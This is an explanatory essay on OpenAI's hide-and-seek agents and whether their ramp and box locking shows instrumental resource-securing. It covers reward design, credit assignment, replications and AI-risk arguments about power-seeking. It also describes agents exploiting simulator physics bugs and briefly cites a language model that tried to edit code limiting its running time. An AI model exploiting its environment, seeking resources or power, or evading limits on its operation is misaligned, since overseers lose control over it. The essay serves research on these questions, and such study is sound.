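# Ramp Defense and Surf Defense in OpenAI's Hide-and-Seek Experiment, and Whether They Show Instrumental Resource-Securing

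## The hide-and-seek game and how its agents were trained

In 2019, the AI company OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards by staying out of sight, and they learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move ("ramp defense"). Much later in training, after the seekers had learned to ride on loose boxes, the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well ("surf defense").

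*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes six stages of strategy, with ramp defense as the fourth and surf defense as the sixth. Some writers on AI safety cite the locking of ramps as an early case of an AI system securing resources because they help its objective. Judging that claim requires knowing what earned reward in this game, what did not, and how agents could learn to lock ramps when locking itself earned no reward.

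### Rules and rewards

The game takes place in an arena that runs on a physics engine, so objects collide, move when pushed and block the view. Each episode (one complete game) has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps, along with immovable walls and rooms in a random layout. Agents can move by applying a force to themselves, grab an object and take it along, and lock an object in place so that only their own team can unlock it. Both teams can do all of this, so whichever team locks a ramp first effectively controls it.

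An episode lasts 240 timesteps. During the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives any hide-and-seek reward. In each of the remaining 144 timesteps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are hidden and -1 if a seeker can see any of them, while every seeker receives the opposite. A hider counts as hidden when no seeker has a line of sight to it, regardless of distance, so it can hide behind a box even if a seeker is nearby.

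OpenAI notes in its web account of the project that this scheme does not reward agents for contact with objects. Moving a box, closing a doorway or locking a ramp helps a hider only if it affects who sees whom afterwards.

The only other term in the reward is a 10-point penalty for an agent that strays too far outside the play area, whatever it does with the ramps. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behavior in AI systems, says that early versions of the arena had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall during their head start and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. According to this account, the hiders always won until the developers enclosed the arena and added the penalty. OpenAI's note on the same behavior, which the technology site Packt Hub repeats, instead describes hiders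 running off with a box, and only "in rare cases".

### Reinforcement learning, self-play and the autocurriculum

OpenAI's agents learned their strategies through reinforcement learning and were not programmed with them. In this form of training, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those followed by more reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The algorithm adjusts the policy, the network that turns an agent's observations into its next action. At the start the policy's choices are close to random, so useful acts occasionally happen by accident. Each time one does, training makes it slightly more probable in similar situations, and these changes add up over millions of episodes.

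The hide-and-seek policy is a small network with about 1.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its input is a list of facts about objects and other agents, such as their positions, rather than a camera image. The list omits anything behind the agent or out of its line of sight. The network has a memory that carries over from one step to the next, so a hider can take account of a ramp it saw moments earlier. Each agent acts only on its own observations and memory.

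The agents trained through self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In hide-and-seek both teams learn at the same time, so each faces opponents that improve roughly as fast as it does. If a novice hider instead faced an expert seeker, it would receive -1 at nearly every step whatever it did, and its score would give the algorithm little information about which actions were better.

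Competition of this kind can also create new problems without a designer. Six months before the OpenAI paper, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "autocurriculum" for a sequence of challenges that arises because each learner has to adapt to the others' adaptations. The paper gives the example of one person alone at a Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the exercise into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

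The same paper warns that competition does not always produce new strategies. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the same three moves indefinitely. The six distinct stages in hide-and-seek are therefore a finding about this game, with its particular objects and rules, and nobody could have predicted them from the use of self-play alone.

### How training can reward an act that pays nothing

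Hiders lock ramps during the preparation phase, when the reward is zero at every step. Linking an action to a much later benefit is a long-standing difficulty in reinforcement learning, known as the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when feedback is delayed and noisy, it is hard to tell a good decision from a lucky outcome.

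A hypothetical example, calculated from the game's rules rather than from training data, shows how much a loose ramp can reduce the hiders' reward. For now, it weights late and early rewards equally. The hiders receive no reward during the 96 preparation steps. If they shut themselves in a fort and it holds, they receive +1 on each of the 144 main steps, for a total of +144. If they build the same fort but leave a ramp loose, and a seeker climbs in after 40 main steps and keeps them in view until the end, they receive 40 - 104 = -64. Securing the ramp therefore raises their total by 208 points, although the step on which a hider secures it gives no reward.

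Baker and colleagues trained the agents with a discount factor of 0.998, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.998. A reward 96 steps away keeps 0.998^96 of its weight, or about 83%. Discounted to the first step of the episode, the gap of 208 points shrinks to about 143, so most of the incentive to secure a ramp remains.

The harder part is determining which action deserves credit, because an episode contains hundreds of actions by as many as six agents, and the final score does not show which one mattered. OpenAI trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which remains one of the most used reinforcement learning algorithms according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). Alongside the policy, PPO uses a second network, the value network (or "critic"), to predict how much reward is still to come from the current situation. An action gets credit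 to the extent that the reward after it exceeds this baseline prediction.

In more detail, the algorithm computes a surprise for every step:

surprise = reward now + 0.998 × (prediction at the next step) - (prediction at this step)

The credit for an act is the surprise on its own step plus the surprises on later steps, with later ones counting for less:

credit = surprise₀ + 0.948 × surprise₁ + 0.948² × surprise₂ + …

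The figure 0.948 is the discount factor multiplied by a second setting, 0.95, which Baker and colleagues also report. Over 96 steps, the weight falls to 0.948^96, or about 0.006, so a surprise that comes only when the seekers start to move adds less than one percent of its size to the credit for an act at the start of the episode. Early acts therefore get their credit through the value network's predictions.

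In this example, if forts have held half the time when a ramp was loose, the value network would predict 40 for a situation with a loose ramp, midway between +144 and -64. When a hider locks the ramp, the prediction rises to 144. The reward on that step is 0, but the surprise (again without discounting) is 0 + 144 - 40 = +104. The locking action therefore gets credit on the step where it happens, long before any seeker can move.

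The value network first has to learn these predictions, and it learns them from the same episodes by comparing what it predicted with the rewards that followed. As long as seekers don't use ramps, a loose ramp does the hiders no harm, so the prediction is the same whether the ramp is locked or loose, and locking it earns no credit. The predictions differ only once seekers climb ramps often enough to lower the hiders' scores. Hiders therefore have no reason to lock ramps until seekers learn to use them during training.

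During training, OpenAI gave the value network the whole scene, including objects and agents that the agent itself could not see. During play, the policy acts without the value network and uses only what the agent can observe. When Baker and colleagues restricted the value network to the agent's own observations, training never got past the third stage, and ramp defense did not appear. A plausible reason is that a hider inside a room often cannot see where the ramps are, and a value network with the same limited view would have trouble linking a ramp's position to the score.

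### Chasing, forts and ramps

The agents initially moved at random. In the first stage, the hiders learned to run away and the seekers learned to chase them, and neither side used the objects.

In the second stage, after about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts during the preparation phase. They pushed boxes into doorways, or moved boxes and loose walls together into a shelter, and locked them so that the seekers could not move them. The hiders were therefore locking the objects they sheltered behind well before they began locking ramps.

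After about 75 million more episodes, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), the seekers reached the third stage, in which they learned to push a ramp against the fort, climb it and jump in. A fort alone no longer kept the hiders out of sight, so the location of the ramps mattered to them for the first time.

Baker told the news site Inverse that the simulation ran nearly 500 million games, enough for all six stages, in less than five days. OpenAI had not released its training system, so Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, rebuilt the training on their own software, keeping the original environment settings, policy design and PPO settings. They reproduced the first four stages, from chasing to ramp locking, and reached the fourth up to five times faster than OpenAI had. Yi Wu co-wrote both papers, so the replication is not fully independent,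 but it makes it unlikely that the sequence was an accident of OpenAI's code.

The agents needed so many games partly because they started from nothing. For comparison, *AgentGarten* (October 2026) describes a version of the game with one hider and one seeker, both played by a pretrained AI model. The model sees rendered images, acts by writing short programs and keeps written notes from one round of five games to the next. The hider built a shelter by round 4, and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. *AgentGarten* cautions against treating the difference in games needed as a ratio of efficiency, since a pretrained model already has abstract knowledge of objects and tools and only has to work out how to apply it. OpenAI's agents had no such knowledge and had never processed a sentence about ramps, forts or keeping things from an opponent, so imitation of people cannot explain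 what the hiders went on to do.

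## How the hiders came to lock away ramps and then boxes

About 10 million episodes after the seekers learned to climb into forts, the hiders learned ramp defense, the fourth stage described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. During the preparation phase, they drag each ramp to the edge of the play area, lock it there, and then build their fort a safe distance away. Once the seekers can move, they cannot shift or unlock the ramps, so they have no way into the fort.

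The hiders learned ramp defense much faster than the seekers had learned to use ramps, probably because the hiders already dragged and locked boxes to build forts and only had to do the same with ramps. The seekers had to find a longer sequence (fetch a ramp, set it against a wall, climb it, jump in), and the early steps earned no reward unless the last one succeeded.

### Where the hiders put the ramps

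Accounts of the experiment sometimes blur two different defenses. Quanta Magazine describes hiders hiding the ramps inside their forts in one picture caption and locking a ramp in place in the next, without explaining that these happened in different arenas. In the main environment, which had random rooms, the hiders took ramps to the edge and locked them. In a simpler arena, which Baker and colleagues call the quadrant environment, they pulled a ramp indoors.

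The quadrant environment has a single room in its lower right corner, with one or two doors whose positions vary between episodes. Two boxes start inside the room, one ramp starts either inside or outside it, and the seekers always start outside. Agents can lock boxes in this environment, but not ramps. If the hiders left a ramp at the edge of the arena, the seekers would soon move it back against the wall of the room, so the hiders bring it inside and then block the doors with the boxes. In one recorded episode, a hider fetches the ramp while its teammate drags a box out of a corner and passes it over.

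Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) later changed this rule in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, training agents in a quadrant arena with a ramp that agents could lock. The hiders learned both defenses, either moving the ramp into the room or pushing it far from the wall and locking it. The ramp's final position seems to matter little, as long as the seekers cannot bring it to the wall.

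The hiders also found a third method, which depends on a flaw in the physics engine. Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at a precise angle, so that it passed through the outer wall and neither team could use it.

### Box surfing and surf defense

Baker and colleagues expected ramp defense to be the last stage. The boxes were too tall to climb without a ramp, and with both ramps locked far from the fort, the seekers appeared to have no tools left. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four stages had surprised the team. The seekers found a way around the defense after roughly another 270 million episodes of training, at about 380 million in all.

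The seekers' new method, box surfing, works because seekers can still climb a ramp that has been locked in place. A seeker drags a loose box to the locked ramp at the edge of the arena, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, rides it to the fort and jumps in.

The ride is possible because an agent can apply a force to move itself whether or not it is touching the ground. Grabbing an object binds the agent to it, so if a seeker stands on a box, grabs it and pushes itself forwards, the box moves with it.

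A person on a crate could not travel this way. To move forwards, they would have to push backwards on the crate, and as long as they held on to it, the two forces would cancel. They would need to push against something outside the crate, such as the floor, whereas the simulated agent can move without pushing against anything.

Dharna and colleagues class both box surfing and pushing ramps through the wall as exploits of the simulator. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not know its environment supported some of the strategies that appeared. A ramp threatens a fort because of ordinary geometry, which the designers intended, but a loose box far from the fort threatens it only because of how this simulator applies force. Under more realistic physics, the hiders would probably have had no reason to lock spare boxes, which affects how much can be concluded from surf defense.

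In this simulator, box surfing gave the hiders a reason to lock away boxes too. In the sixth stage, surf defense, they lock the ramps and all the boxes they do not need, then build their fort from the rest. A seeker can still climb a locked ramp and step onto a locked box, but the box will not move. Quanta Magazine puts the start of this stage at 458 million games, almost 80 million after the start of box surfing.

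Surf defense takes far more work than ramp defense because there are two ramps but up to nine boxes. In an episode with nine boxes, a lone hider would have 96 steps to deal with 11 objects, or fewer than nine steps for each, including the trips between them. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that larger teams divide the work, but the gain is small compared with the number of extra hiders.

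The defense was also incomplete, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned it. Baker and colleagues think this was probably because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time before they have locked every box. Locking boxes could still be the better choice in each episode while the seekers got better at surfing faster than the hiders got better at preventing it.

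### How the researchers tracked the stages

Each team's reward depends on how well the other team is playing, so reward alone could not show when a new strategy had appeared. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked the furthest that any box or ramp moved, both in the preparation phase and over the game, and how many objects of each type were locked at the end of each period. They plotted these figures for three separate training runs, along with the average.

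The amount that agents move and lock objects changes with each stage. When the hiders learn to build forts, they move and lock many more boxes during the preparation phase. When the seekers learn to use ramps, ramp movement increases after the seekers are free. Box surfing only slightly increases box movement in that same period, and surf defense increases the number of boxes locked during preparation.

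These measurements are fairly crude. Baker and colleagues point out that the total distance an object moved does not reveal its direction, so the figures alone cannot show whether agents dragged a ramp to the edge or to a fort. The descriptions of the strategies also depend on watching recorded games. The counts of locked objects are better evidence because they measure locking directly.

### When ramp defense did not appear

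The default model took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion simulated steps, over 34 hours to reach ramp defense. This is somewhat more than the 110 million episodes given by adding the rounded figures for the first four stages. Several changes to the training setup prevented ramp defense from appearing within the training the researchers allowed.

One of these was the batch size, which is the amount of recorded play that the algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the networks. The default batch had 64,000 chunks of ten steps each. With 32,000 chunks, the agents needed about as many episodes to reach ramp defense, but more hours. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, they never reached it in the allotted number of episodes. This may be because a secured ramp helps in only some episodes, so luck can obscure its average benefit in a small sample.

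The value network's view also mattered. The run with a restricted view stalled at ramp use, but it had only the same computing budget as the others, so longer training might still have produced ramp defense. Other changes slowed progress without stopping it. With a separate policy network for each agent, the agents went through all six stages but needed more episodes. Giving each agent its own lock, instead of one that its whole team could undo, could drastically increase the amount of training needed.

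Baker and colleagues also reduced the variety of the arenas step by step while keeping the batch size constant:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
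| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

With random walls, the agents reached surf defense even in games of one hider against one seeker. Without walls, they reached ramp defense only when team sizes varied. In two of the one-against-one versions without walls, the hiders ran away holding boxes in front of them. A hider that carries its cover leaves the seeker no fort to climb into, so the seeker has little use for ramps and the hider gains nothing by locking them.

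Walls probably help because a lone hider can close off a room with one or two boxes, whereas in an open arena it has to build every side of its shelter. Baker and colleagues explain more generally that variety helps because only a very specific set of actions with a tool raises the reward, so agents rarely discover it by chance. Random layouts sometimes start a game with most of the necessary steps already done, such as with a ramp close to a wall.

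Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their method restarts games from situations reached in earlier play, favoring those where the value network's predictions are changing quickly or uncertain. While the seekers were learning to use ramps, the method most often started them close to the walls of the room. With this method, the agents reached ramp defense in half as many samples as with ordinary self-play.

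### Variants with food

In all these versions, the hiders' only positive reward came from staying hidden. Baker and colleagues also tested a version with a second source of reward, five food pellets near the center of the arena, each worth up to +1 per step. The hiders could eat only after the preparation phase, when they were close to the food and no hider was in the seekers' sight.

The agents went through the same first four stages. In a recorded episode from the end of this sequence, the hiders lock the ramps at the boundary, build a fort around the food and eat inside it. The amount of food eaten fell while the seekers were learning to chase, rose once the hiders could build forts, levelled off when the seekers started using ramps, and rose again once the hiders learned ramp defense. Locking ramps now protected two sources of reward, since a seeker inside the fort would end both the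 hiding and the eating.

A second version had no ramps and a single food pellet, which reappeared elsewhere in a central square each time a hider ate it. To keep eating, the hiders needed a fort that covered the whole square. When the square's sides were one fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build such a fort after about 45 billion samples. With a smaller square, they needed about a third as many. When the square's sides were a quarter as long as the arena's, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The food reward was the same, but collecting it reliably required a larger fort, and training settled on the easier strategy.

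The food protection game dropped the reward for hiding. Fifty food pellets were scattered over a large central square, and the arena had seven elongated boxes but no ramps. Each pellet a seeker collected gave the seekers +3 and the hiders −3. Only the hiders could move during the first 100 of the 200 steps, and they could not move during the last 60. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible.

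During the preparation phase, the hiders instead pushed the two immobile seekers into a corner, then walled them in with elongated boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to bring a box without blocking the others' way out. The behavior appeared after about 70 billion samples, and the researchers describe it as a complete surprise.

After the preparation phase, the game penalized hiders for staying near the walls. When Baker and colleagues removed this penalty, the same strategy appeared after half as much training, and one hider stayed inside the trap. When they applied the penalty throughout the episode, learning took twice as long, and the hiders learned to stay near the center and push the seekers away with a long box.

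This result complicates the description of the hiders as securing resources. Apart from the penalty, only the food affected anyone's score, and the hiders left it in the open. Enclosing either the seekers or the food keeps the food from being eaten. Two seekers that cannot move are much easier to enclose than fifty scattered pellets, so the hiders used the boxes to control their opponents.

### Later re-runs of the game

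Other researchers have since rebuilt the game, and some of their agents learned ramp defense. After reproducing the first four stages, Mei and colleagues doubled the play area without lengthening the episodes, so the hiders had to search more ground in the same preparation time. They measured progress by the number of ramps locked before the seekers could move. The hiders still learned to lock ramps, but took almost twice as long with the same computing resources.

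Chen and colleagues also reproduced four stages, in a much smaller game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The hiders' average reward per episode rose from about -20 in the chasing stage to about 30 when they built forts, fell to 25 when the seeker learned to use the ramp, and reached about 40 with ramp defense. Chen and colleagues treat this last stage as a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. A fifth stage would be hard to reach in this arena, because the hiders lock the only box in the doorway and leave nothing to surf on. Yi Wu of the original team co-wrote this paper too.

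A third project rebuilt the game mainly to make it run faster. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, ran it on their Madrona engine at 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. They estimate that the 115 billion steps needed for all the stages would take about a day and a half. This projection is based on the simulator's speed, so it does not count as a replication of any stage.

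*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) reports that strategies emerged with batches about one-twentieth the size of OpenAI's. Unlike the original game, its episodes ended early once a seeker reached a hider, so it does not overturn the finding that ramp defense needed large batches in the original. *AgentGarten* reports no ramp defense by its pretrained models.

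None of these projects reports box surfing or surf defense. Their absence is weak evidence against the last two stages, because the replication by Mei and colleagues aimed only at the first four, and OpenAI needed more than three times as many episodes to reach surf defense as ramp defense. Still, the evidence for locking spare boxes comes only from OpenAI's own runs, whereas ramp locking has appeared in several training systems and arenas.

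## Why safety writers call the locking instrumental, and whether the agents had a goal

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give the example of money, which people want mainly for what it can buy. They contrast instrumental goals with intrinsic ones, such as a hobby that someone enjoys for its own sake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly defines instrumental goals as ones that an agent "does not directly value" but pursues to achieve another goal.

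Both definitions concern what an agent values or wants, while the evidence about the hiders is almost entirely about what they do. Calling the locking of a ramp "instrumental" could mean any of three things:

- Locking is useful: it raises the hiders' later reward by keeping seekers out of the fort.
- Training selected locking because it was useful: hiders that locked ramps tended to get more reward, so the algorithm made locking more probable.
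- The hider has a purpose: it locks the ramp in order to stay hidden. For this to be true, something in the network has to represent staying hidden as an outcome to bring about, and the locking has to depend on it.

A person can do something out of a habit that formed because the act was useful, without having any purpose in doing it now. For example, people get into the habit of locking their front door because it keeps burglars out. Someone who locks an empty house on the morning of its demolition is acting only from habit, since there is nothing left to protect.

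The LessWrong essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* makes a related distinction between the process that shapes an agent in training and whatever the agent pursues when it acts. Only the second continues after training stops. A trained hider will lock ramps in a game where nobody calculates a reward, and even during training the policy never received the reward as input.

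### How safety writers cite the experiment

The most explicit safety reading is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's central worry is that AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do will have reasons to seek it. He writes that rudimentary systems are already "discovering" the usefulness of acquiring resources (the quotation marks are his), and he gives hide-and-seek as his example. He counts the boxes and ramps as resources because what the agents do with them can greatly affect their reward.

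Carlsmith doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it has four premises:

1. The boxes and ramps carried no direct reward.
2. The agents learned to control them because control affected their reward.
3. Money, computing power and infrastructure stand in the same relation to many real objectives.
4. Sufficiently capable planners will recognize this.

Hide-and-seek can test only the first two, since the others are about real economies and more capable systems.

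Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside cite a different part of the experiment. They say the hiders learned tool use "as an instrumental goal, which made them more powerful", but they describe the hiders building shelters and don't mention locking ramps. Ramp defense better illustrates a means that is separate from its end. A shelter blocks the seekers' view, which is almost exactly what the game rewards, whereas locking a ramp at the far edge of the arena helps a hider only by keeping seekers from using it. Hendrycks and colleagues also draw heavily on other work by Carlsmith in discussing power-seeking, so the two citations aren't fully independent.

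Recent writing tends to use the experiment for other purposes. Dharna and colleagues use it to illustrate simulator exploits, and *AgentGarten* uses it to mark milestones in learning to use tools. Writers now look to language models for signs of power-seeking. *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* (2025), from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists a model that tried to edit the code limiting its running time. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how readily language-model agents pursue instrumental behaviors. Researchers can search a language model's text for reasons, though the stated reasons may not be the real ones, whereas the hide-and-seek policy outputs only movements, grabs and locks.

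### Whether reward explains the locking

The first premise holds for the main arena, where the reward depended on visibility and on the agents' own positions. It needs a small correction for the quadrant arena, which Carlsmith seems to have had in mind, since he describes hiders securing a single ramp inside their room. In that arena, Baker and colleagues also penalized agents for taking an object outside the environment, so the reward did depend directly on objects. But the penalty gave hiders no reason to bring a ramp indoors, so the correction barely weakens Carlsmith's argument.

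A more important qualification is that the designers made locking a single yes-or-no action, so the hiders only had to learn which objects to lock, where, and when. Carlsmith himself points out that the experimenters were not trying to discourage the agents from controlling objects and seem to have set up the game to see whether the agents would use tools.

The strongest evidence for the second premise is that hiders began locking ramps away only after seekers had learned to climb them. If agents tended to lock whatever was nearby regardless of reward, ramp defense should not have depended on what the seekers could do.

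A comparison with a different kind of reward supports this. Baker and colleagues trained other agents with the same network design and training settings, but paid them for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for hiding or seeking. The bonus was

bonus = 0.1 / √N

where N is the number of times that the agent had already encountered the situation. When only the positions of the boxes counted as part of the situation, the agents moved boxes around a great deal, since that was the only way to earn more. When the researchers also counted rotation and velocity, or everything an agent could observe, box movement fell substantially. Agents could then collect the bonus without pushing boxes to new places. This comparison measured movement rather than locking, but it suggests that agents in this simulator handle objects to the extent that their reward depends on it.

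Both premises therefore hold, provided that "because" in the second refers to the history of training. Locking ramps was useful, and training selected it for that reason. Carlsmith's wording is mostly consistent with this reading. He writes that the agents "learned behavior responsive to this fact". Whether a hider locks a ramp in order to stay hidden is a separate question, and he concedes that it isn't clear how much planning to attribute to these agents.

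### Habit or goal

Baker and colleagues write that the agents "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". Recorded games give this impression, but a much simpler process could produce the same behavior. The network could have learned a rule like "if preparation time is left and a ramp is nearby, drag it to the edge and lock it", followed by a similar rule for building the fort. The policy receives the remaining preparation time as an input, so it could use such a rule. A hider following it would defend its fort well without representing a seeker, a climb or the state of being hidden.

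*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) explains why training might produce rules of this kind. Its argument covers PPO and similar algorithms, in which reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a can might learn a routine for grabbing whatever looks like trash in the middle of its view. It can learn this without forming a concept of reward or wanting reward.

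Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal. He compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

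Hiders tended to be rewarded when they were out of sight, when their fort was intact and, once seekers could climb ramps, when the ramps were locked. Training alone could not determine which of these, if any, a hider would come to pursue. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe how a means can become an end, as when people keep accumulating money they have no plans to spend. They think the same could happen in reinforcement learning. A hider might then pursue locked ramps for their own sake, which would make locking them a goal, but no longer an instrumental one.

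Turner's argument does not rule out goals, though it is sometimes read that way. He expects capable agents to pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as getting trash put away. The argument counts against the idea that hiders lock ramps to collect points, but they could still be locking them to stay hidden. Turner also says he is unsure about his model, in which he uses everyday words such as "thoughts" to describe changes to a network's numbers.

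Some researchers have doubted that systems of this period had goals in any strong sense. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) suggests that there was so little evidence of power-seeking at the time because it may require more goal-directedness than models then had. One researcher quoted there thinks that chatbots' flattery, which could be seen as gaining influence over users, is probably a reinforced heuristic rather than an intentional bid for power. A hider's fixed routine for ramps would fit the same description, and the hide-and-seek network is far smaller than those chatbots.

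However, neither small size nor this style of training rules out planning. PPO is "model-free", meaning that the programmers supply no separate component for predicting what an action will lead to. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that a model-free agent had learned to form plans inside its network when playing Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto target squares. The way OpenAI trained the hiders is therefore not enough to show that the habit explanation is right.

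### Extra ramps and unfamiliar tasks

Carlsmith notes in passing that a version of his argument can be made without referring to planning. If a system brings about a certain outcome in many complex situations, and its behavior carries over to a new one where power would help, we can expect it to seek power there too. This version depends on how far the behavior carries over. Baker and colleagues ran two kinds of test that are relevant to this, although they designed neither to look for goals.

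The first put trained agents into games larger than any they had trained on, with no further learning. With three or four ramps instead of the usual two, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. It also declined slowly when the researchers used four to six hiders instead of at most three, and it stayed stable when they added boxes.

This rules out a script that works only for exactly two ramps, but the agents could still have learned a general rule for dealing with any ramp in view. The network's design makes such a rule easy to learn because it processes every ramp with the same learned weights and then combines the results, so what it learns about one ramp also applies to a third or fourth. The test also recorded the hiders' reward, not how many ramps they locked. The seekers had never trained with extra ramps either, and may have used them poorly.

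The second kind of test measured whether skills from hide-and-seek would help agents learn something else. In the shelter-building task, a single agent had 150 steps to surround a fixed cylinder using three long boxes and five square ones. At each step, the simulator sent 100 rays from the outer walls towards the cylinder and deducted 0.001 points for each one that reached it, so an agent that left the cylinder completely exposed would lose 0.1 points per step, or 15 over the episode. The task closely resembles building a fort, so a hider with a general grasp of how to block lines of sight should have had a head start.

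Agents that had first trained on hide-and-seek reached the same final score as agents starting from random settings, but learned slightly more slowly. In another comparison, networks from the first stage, when agents only ran and chased, did about as well on the two building tasks as networks from later stages, which had trained through hundreds of millions of games of building forts and locking ramps.

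Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills are "entangled", meaning that the network does not store them in separate parts that a new task could reuse. On three other tasks, the pretrained agents did slightly better than the untrained ones. Two of these tasks involved locking boxes, but they also required agents to find their way between rooms and remember where they had been. On the one where an agent locks a box and returns to its starting point, the sixth-stage network did 20% better than the first-stage one. The researchers credit the improvement to better memory. Both tasks also rewarded agents directly for locking, so the results are not evidence that the agents valued locking for itself.

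The shelter result is evidence against the agents having a concept of shelter that transfers to new tasks, but it is weaker evidence against their having a goal of staying hidden. The new task rewarded hiding a cylinder, which an agent whose only goal was to hide itself would have no reason to do. The task also had no opponents or ramps, and the researchers reset the final layer of each network before retraining. An agent that was good at building shelters for itself might still need practice at enclosing a cylinder, particularly after losing part of what it had learned.

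A more direct test would break the link between locking ramps and staying hidden. For instance, researchers could put trained hiders in an arena with seekers that cannot climb, and give the hiders evidence of this during the game. If the hiders kept locking ramps, they would be acting from habit or treating locked ramps as a goal in themselves. If they stopped and used the time to strengthen the fort, this would suggest that they had been locking ramps for a purpose, although a rule that took the seekers' behavior into account could produce the same change. Baker and colleagues report no such test.

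### What researchers know about the network's internals

Even a better behavioral test would leave some doubt, because different internal processes can produce the same actions. Bush and colleagues reduced this doubt for their Sokoban agent by looking for information in the network that a planner would need, examining how plans formed from it, and then altering the plans to check that the agent's moves changed accordingly. The last step matters most, because a network can contain information that has no influence on what it does.

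The agent's ability to use extra computing time appeared at the same point in training as these plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the planning process in a Sokoban network in more detail. It cites an earlier finding that the solve rate improved by 4.7% when the network received the first position ten times, for extra computing time. An agent with only a fixed set of reactions would gain little from that time.

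No comparable study of the hide-and-seek network appears to exist. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2022) examined four versions of the policy that OpenAI had released, from running and chasing to ramp defense. They recorded 100 games with each version, mixed the recordings together and used an algorithm to group them by behavior, without telling it which version had produced each game. The groups matched OpenAI's labels well, which supports treating ramp defense as a distinct strategy. But the method uses only positions and actions, not the network's internal state.

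Baker and colleagues looked inside the network once, to test whether it keeps track of objects it can no longer see. They held an agent in place while six boxes moved left or right and disappeared behind walls, then trained a small classifier to read from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. First-stage agents did extremely well, but agents from later stages lost the ability. The result is not evidence about why hiders lock ramps.

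A similar method could address that question, since the released policies include one that performs ramp defense. Researchers would need to check whether a hider's memory contains a prediction that a seeker will use the ramp to reach the fort, then erase or reverse that prediction as the hider heads for the ramp. If the hider then left the ramp alone, that would be the first direct evidence that it locks ramps to stay hidden.

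## Whether the locking shows a general tendency to secure resources

Carlsmith cites ramp locking as a small example of a broad pattern in which AI systems gather resources because resources help with almost any goal. One game can support such a broad claim only if locking a ramp is enough like gathering a resource, and if agents with other goals would also lock ramps.

### Acquiring a resource or denying it to a rival

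People usually secure a resource in order to use it. A bakery buys flour to bake with, and would want it even if it had no competitors. The hiders had little use for a ramp. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that ramps aren't obviously useful to the hiders directly, but notes that seekers can use them to get past the hiders' defenses, which gives hiders a reason to lock the ramps up or remove them. He adds that the same dynamic could matter in conflicts between AI systems and people.

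Without seekers, the hiders would not have this reason to lock the ramps, because they would receive +1 on every main step wherever the ramps were. The same is true of the spare boxes in surf defense, which the hiders lock but don't use.

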